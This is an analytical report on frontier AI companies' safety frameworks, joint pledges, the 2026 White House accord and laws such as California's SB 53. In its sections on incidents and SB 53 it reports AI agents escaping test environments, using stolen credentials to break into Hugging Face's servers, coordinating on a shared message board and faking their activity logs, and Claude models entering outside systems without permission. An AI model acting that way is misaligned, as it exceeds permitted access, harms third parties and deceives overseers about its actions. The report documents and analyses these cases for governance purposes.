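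On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a capability threshold in the company's safety framework, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the framework removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, which AI would reach when it could compress two years of progress into one.

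Anthropic has since had trouble defining this doubling. If computing power normally triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a normal year brings a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' improvement, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold concerns the overall pace of progress. It would not count the threshold as met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed progress enough to keep the pace the same.

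In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

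On 10 November Anthropic said in a share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The policy called for ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and complete records of AI development that other AI systems would search for signs of trouble, but it did not require Anthropic to pause. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold called for security against government-backed hackers. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke its exception for rivals' conduct.

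Anthropic still deserves credit for declaring the threshold met, since the evidence was borderline enough that it could have waited. Admitting it may have been easier because the consequences were now less severe, which is what supporters of the new policy had hoped for.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally graded risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI promised to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model whose risk remained critical. In April 2025 it reduced the levels to two, high and critical. Models rated high need adequate safeguards before release, and models rated critical also need them during development.

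The same revision allowed OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the rival. The public announcement is useful because it would let outsiders see whether OpenAI had used the clause. But a single careless competitor could trigger the clause, and OpenAI decides whether the other conditions hold.

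Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists "critical capability levels" and uses early-warning tests meant to identify a model before it reaches one. In September 2025 the company added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. It also said in 2025 that following its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones.

All three companies therefore make some of their strongest precautions depend on what rivals do. Chemical companies had a similar problem with free riders, but their association at least applied one code to every member. Each AI company writes its own framework and decides for itself when a rival's conduct justifies an exception.

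### What the frameworks made companies do

The frameworks did lead to some costly work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. Its researchers had reported earlier that year that a version of the new classifiers added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model and blocked slightly more harmless requests. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy. The company has an interest in saying so, but it had published the requirement well before it built the safeguards, and it was paying for them on every conversation they checked. OpenAI activated safeguards against biological misuse in July 2025, when it gave its ChatGPT agent a High rating.

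The protection had a large gap. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for 11 months the classifiers were missing from exchanges with the contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. The danger may have been modest, since contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But readers of the policy could not have known at the time that Anthropic wasn't applying it everywhere. This resembles decoupling, although the gap seems to have been an oversight and came to light through the new risk reports.

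Anthropic's most visible sacrifice was giving up general sales of its most capable model for about two months in 2026. In April it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

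Anthropic held back a model when its policy didn't require it to, two months after dropping its promise to hold models back. The framework deserves little credit for this decision, because it had no threshold for hacking. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 had even removed the earlier policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic may have acted out of principle, or because it feared being blamed for a wave of attacks. The limited release also brought it publicity.

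### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's framework covers hacking. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. OpenAI's framework ties the safeguards a model needs to its rating, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For Critical models, the 2025 version of the framework also required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate.

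OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of it and monitored how it used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also limited access to the model's strongest hacking functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work, even work unrelated to security, for an attack and slow or stop it. Such interruptions hurt the business of a company that sells AI agents for long, unsupervised tasks.

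OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was rated Critical. The release came 27 days after the first announcement, so any halt in development was short. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has the same rating.

OpenAI responded to the Critical rating by adding protections, and it released the model after judging them good enough. The episode shows that the framework can change how a company releases a model. It is much weaker evidence that the safeguards work, because an attack that a filter prevented leaves little trace and OpenAI controls most of the records.

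### Grading the frameworks from outside

The French nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025. Its 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and organises the people responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, which means that much of what SaferAI looked for was missing from every framework.

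Almost none of the companies quantified the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. SaferAI graded Anthropic before version 3.0 of its safety framework, while its promise to pause was still in place.

The low marks partly reflect the choice of standard. A nuclear operator can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, but nobody has comparable records for AI systems that don't exist yet. Still, a company that doesn't state how much risk is too much can always conclude that the current amount is acceptable.

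The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its AI Safety Index, it collects evidence about each company and asks a panel of independent experts to assign letter grades. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other companies received a D or worse. No company received higher than a D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

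Such grades can push companies to publish more, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone is safer. A reader of Anthropic's framework could not have discovered that 133 million exchanges ran without classifiers, and would not have predicted that the company would hold back Mythos Preview. A company can also raise its score by writing a better document. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness because they checked procedures more than results. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures.

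### Evaluators who depend on the company

METR can see more than the graders can because companies give it access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

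That is a plausible reason, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewing organisations from having a financial interest in the company. But readers still have to trust METR's judgement without being able to check it, as the public had to trust INPO's inspectors at nuclear plants.

OpenAI also brought in METR after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. METR published a detailed report in late August.

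On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

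OpenAI did not publicly explain what the researchers had disclosed, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Someone doing useful safety work can still mishandle a company's legitimate secrets. But evaluators invited into a company learn much of what they know from its employees. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had already made their former colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company.

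## Joint pledges by AI companies, from 2023 to the 2026 White House accord

AI companies have also made safety promises together, usually to a government. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

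The companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack each model before release to look for dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-made images and audio, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study the risks to society, and support work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

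The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available. The September version covered models more powerful than the signer's own best model, so it also applied to companies that might never build a world-leading one. Neither version assigned anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

### Scoring sixteen companies on what they published

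Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company got a point only if something it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had taken the action in question. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

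Many of the disagreements came from vague wording. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying how. Meta got that point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, so the scores are fairly generous.

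| Group or commitment | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3 |
| Signed in July 2023 (7 companies) | 69.0 |
| Signed in September 2023 (8 companies) | 44.6 |
| Labelling AI-made images and audio | 92.2 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4 |
| Protecting model weights | 17 |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. The score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no image or audio models got most of those points automatically. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 83.9%.

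Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results section, but the average can't be 22.9% if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.

Both groups of signers had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the later group's lower score probably isn't due to lack of time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The gap may therefore reflect which companies signed first, and it doesn't show that signing early made a company more careful. The pollution records of Responsible Care's members likewise partly reflected which companies had joined.

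The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the rest. Most of the six earned a point for sharing information about risks because they were members, but that was one question out of 30, worth only about 3 percentage points, so it explains little of the gap.

### Why missing evidence doesn't prove a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in full and still scored badly. Secrecy is also sometimes sensible, since a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. Companies may also lack permission to reveal what they have shared with a government or another firm. Some signers hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

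Secrecy doesn't excuse every score of zero, however. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned credit on two of the three questions about model weights by describing their security in general terms, and other companies could have done the same. Companies also had good reason to publicize rewards for reporting flaws, since people need to know about a reward to claim it, yet eight companies scored zero on that measure.

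Earning a point is also weak evidence that a pledge changed what a company did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company trying to sell a model would do that without a pledge. The average score of 53% measures how much companies disclosed, which could be higher or lower than the share of promises they kept. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after making such a pledge, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done without it.

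### The Seoul deadline

The next joint pledge was easier to check. In May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the news service Nordot, each agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure its models' risks, if it had not already done so. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

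Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge required little new from them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the first half of February 2025, which suggests the deadline mattered. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six.

Other signers did less. Williams and Freund counted only twelve companies with a framework by early 2026. Even if all twelve were among the original sixteen Seoul signers, at least four signers still had no framework about a year after the deadline.

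The pledge carried no penalty for being late. xAI's delay evidently didn't exclude it from a new safety agreement, which its leader and those of five other companies signed at the White House in September 2026. The deadline made it possible to see who had kept the promise, but nobody could force the others to keep it. Publishing on time was also weak evidence of quality, since SaferAI gave the frameworks low marks.

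### The incidents behind the 2026 accord

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI innovation and security, and the next day OpenAI published its own plan for a federal system to govern frontier AI. Khan (2026) notes in *MARKUP* that two members of Congress, one from each party, also had a draft bill. In early August the leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework with the government at a White House meeting. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller companies were unhappy with it.

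Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

People inside the industry were also warning about the dangers of AI. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. President Trump dismissed such warnings as "hoaxes". On 29 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in.

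Later that day Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the July 2023 pledge, did not sign the accord.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the safety failures. The accord's text supports this description, because it specifically directs companies to stop their models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.

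The threat of a federal law was a much weaker influence. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposed legislation and Congress was deadlocked. The preemption model of Maxwell and colleagues predicts that companies facing so little threat of legislation will offer very little. But the AI companies also had lawsuits to worry about. OpenAI was facing a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

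### Four layers of control

The accord asks any company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as unintended access to outside systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
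3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This resembles the way large companies check their accounts. Each layer checks the one below, so a manager who wanted to hide a dangerous result would have to get it past an internal team, an outsider and the board. It also goes further than the 2023 commitments, which included outside red-teaming of models but no independent check of the company's own controls.

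The accord doesn't specify what the controls must achieve. A company could have all four layers and still decide to release a dangerous model, because the text sets no maximum level of risk. The accord also had no deadlines or penalties when the companies signed it.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models, although the accord relies on external auditors to do much the same thing. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors. The omission is notable because the FTC can punish a company for breaking a public promise, as it did with TRUSTe.

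The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it similarly. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done. The accord's reference to future law is vague enough to fit both views.

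In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves important questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies would reduce the risks.

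### The dates added in December

Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October the administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026).

On 3 December the task force met the signatories and agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The White House's list of companies now includes SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, instead of xAI.

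| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

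The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since by New Year anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But they are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitment to a board review is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

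The order of the dates is also a little odd, because companies have to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Each company's standards are also internal, so six companies could all pass their audits while being held to different standards.

The White House has published shared deadlines but no record of what each company has done since September. Some companies had parts of the system before they signed. Anthropic and OpenAI had both let METR examine their work, and OpenAI had a board committee overseeing safety. Hiring an auditor may therefore change less at those two companies than at ones that had faced little outside scrutiny.

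OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers ten days after it signed the accord, which has also raised doubts about how outside scrutiny will work. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, external auditors will need employees who feel safe answering their questions.

The choice of auditor matters too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and could benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but the question is still a good one because each company will hire its own auditor.

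### A standards body without the government

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might answer Desai's question. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to attract skilled staff and pay for a lot of computing.

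Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each published a plan for AI regulation by then. According to *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), they agreed on independent testing and a body led by the United States but differed over the government's role.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google worked together on a plan for an AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks started before Amodei publicly called for joint work on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would be modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, which gets its powers from federal law.

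The companies also wanted federal oversight of their body. That would have required the administration's support, and a draft executive order failed to win enough of it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the companies were going ahead by themselves. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December.

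*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's standards would cover pre-release tests, the reporting of safety incidents and the certification of outside auditors. Its founders have not explained how it would enforce them. Without a law behind it, the authority couldn't make anyone join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave and continue selling its models, whereas a broker who leaves FINRA has to stop trading with the public.

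The authority would also lack some of the government's knowledge. OpenAI itself pointed out in June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that the government has classified intelligence, secure computing and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which no private company can replicate. A private body could ask the government for help but couldn't insist on it.

Certifying auditors is perhaps the most useful thing the authority could do, but it will probably come too late for the accord's first deadline. The six signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, so most will have to choose before the authority has certified any.

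Companies could also develop common standards with the British government. Its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, wants to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards, according to the institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The institute could supply the expertise that a private body lacks, but not the legal force, because it isn't trying to impose requirements.

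### The case for common standards and the fear of a cartel

Common standards could remove a penalty that careful companies now face. Suppose two companies each have a model ready for release, and an extra month of testing would reduce the risk of a disaster that would hurt both. Each company's testing is worth 10 units to itself and 10 to its rival. If only one tests, it loses 30 units of sales to the other and ends up 20 worse off. If both test, each gains 20 from the lower risk and loses perhaps 5 from the delay, so each ends up 15 better off. Neither will test alone, but both would benefit from a rule that required both to test.

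Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe roughly this problem when they make some of their precautions depend on what rivals do. If all three had to pass the same tests, none could use the others' carelessness as a reason to relax its precautions.

But the rule has to be hard to break. In the example, a company that launches while its rival is still testing gains 10 from the rival's caution and 30 in sales, for a total of 40, compared with 15 if it follows the rule. A company that cheats can gain more when the others are more careful, and so can one that never joins. Reports name only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, so a strict standard could send customers to Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer.

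Critics worry that the rules would favor the companies writing them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to his largest competitors setting them.

The cost of testing supports his argument. If testing a model properly costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 5% for one that takes in $100 million. The founders could also influence which auditors are certified to approve competitors' models. The NASD's dealers used similar influence to delay small firms' applications.

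The authority could reduce this problem by applying its strictest rules only to the most powerful models. Hassabis's proposal was already about those models, and few small companies can afford to build them. But the founders would still decide where to set the limit, and Gomez's complaint was mainly about who makes such decisions. Public members on the board, or a government agency that had to approve the rules, would be a better answer, though Washington has so far declined to provide one.

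An agreement among rivals to delay their products could also violate competition law, even if they made it for good reasons. An exception like the one Maxwell and colleagues favoured for agreements on pollution would help the authority, but its members couldn't grant it to themselves.

Others object to self-regulation altogether. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it too, according to Stan. The founders might partly agree, since their first choice was a body with federal oversight.

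## How frontier AI commitments measure against the markers

California became the first American state to give AI companies' safety frameworks legal backing when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into something the public can evaluate and enforce. It took effect on 1 January 2026, so a company's framework can now be legally binding, at least until its wording changes.

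### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) places the main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in over $500 million in the previous year.

Each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. In the framework, the company has to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, protects model weights and uses outside assessors, but it decides what to promise on each point.

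The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks or about whether it follows its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

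Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

1. A catastrophic risk causes harm.
2. Someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results.
3. A company loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
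4. A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

California's AI law bars companies from retaliating against employees who report safety risks and requires large developers to let them report anonymously, according to the National Law Review. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. A California State Assembly analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors.

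*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.law, allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a company breaks its own framework, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. But penalties for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit could force the company to hand over internal documents.

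### A promise the company can rewrite

SB 53 holds a company to whatever its framework currently says. A company that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

Suppose a framework promises extra safeguards for any model that scores above 70 on a test of weapons knowledge, and a new model scores 75. Releasing it without those safeguards would break the law. If the company first raises the threshold to 80 and explains why, it can release the same model without the safeguards and still comply with its framework.

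Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development less than two months after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned such promises, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

A law like this may even encourage companies to make vaguer promises, because they can't break commitments they never made. Google withdrew from the EU's fact-checking commitments before they could carry legal weight. But California's fine is probably too small to have been the main reason for the AI companies' retreat, and Anthropic gave several other reasons.

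The law still makes a framework harder to abandon than an ordinary company policy. A large developer can't quietly delete it and has to give a public reason for weakening it. FINRA is more constrained, because it needs the SEC's approval for most rule changes.

### The break-in that California's law didn't cover

The first big test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well the models could hack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Mission Local reports that METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

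On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a state emergency services official, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The category for deception doesn't, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, so the faked logs might have qualified. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which gives officials wide discretion to decide that an incident doesn't count.

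The gap was partly deliberate. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. According to the Assembly's analysis, some incidents now count only if they result in harm.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway and invited outside investigators, but it limited their review. Mission Local reports that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had responded. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

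California has since pursued OpenAI by other means. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). In November he sued, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the accusation that OpenAI built agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect" users. The state could therefore act on an incident that OpenAI had no duty to report, but only after the incident became public.

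Supporters of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for a modest law, but it depends on the state receiving the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, acknowledges that California still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

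### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York and Illinois have passed laws much like California's. Both give companies 72 hours to report most critical incidents and allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require companies to register from the same month, but its framework rules don't start until 2028, so neither state can yet enforce the main duties.

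*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The company chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must see unredacted documents and describe any material departures from the law. The company must then publish the report, with redactions where appropriate.

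These rules deal with some of the conflicts of interest that weakened TRUSTe's privacy seal. But the auditor will assess whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which lets the company decide most of the framework's content. An auditor could therefore truthfully approve a company that follows a weak framework, which was also a problem with Responsible Care's certificates.

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American rules, with its strictest duties starting at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. Companies must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how. Its signatories agree to use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they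 can't find anyone qualified.

Under the code, providers should also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would fit that description better than it would fit any in SB 53. Under the act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, so there has been little time for enforcement.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

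The FTC can act against an AI company without a law on AI, because federal law already bans deceptive business practices. The agency considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. TRUSTe's false claim about its yearly reviews was enough for the FTC to bring a case.

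The FTC demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* connects the demands to growing public concern about frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), relaying an Axios source, says that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies. The marketing materials could show what the companies told customers about safety.

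This law would be harder to apply to a safety framework than to a privacy seal. A company that openly withdraws a promise isn't misleading anyone who signs up afterwards. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to keep the promise, or continued to advertise it after abandoning it. The agency would also have to show that customers cared, and someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may never have heard of its maker's policy on biological weapons.

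The TRUSTe case isn't an encouraging precedent either, because it came years late and ended in a small payment. The FTC's current inquiry shows the agency is paying attention but hasn't yet led to a penalty.

### How real the threat of regulation is

The federal government has spent much of the past two years trying to limit AI regulation. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it, according to CSIS. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that two attempts to override such laws had failed in Congress by April 2026. In March 2026, the White House had asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to replace state laws.

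But the administration has intervened when it saw a threat to national security. CSIS reports that on 12 June the administration used export controls to block people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Its June order on testing models before release made the testing only voluntary. The government can evidently restrict a model quickly, but nothing obliges it to act when a company breaks a safety promise.

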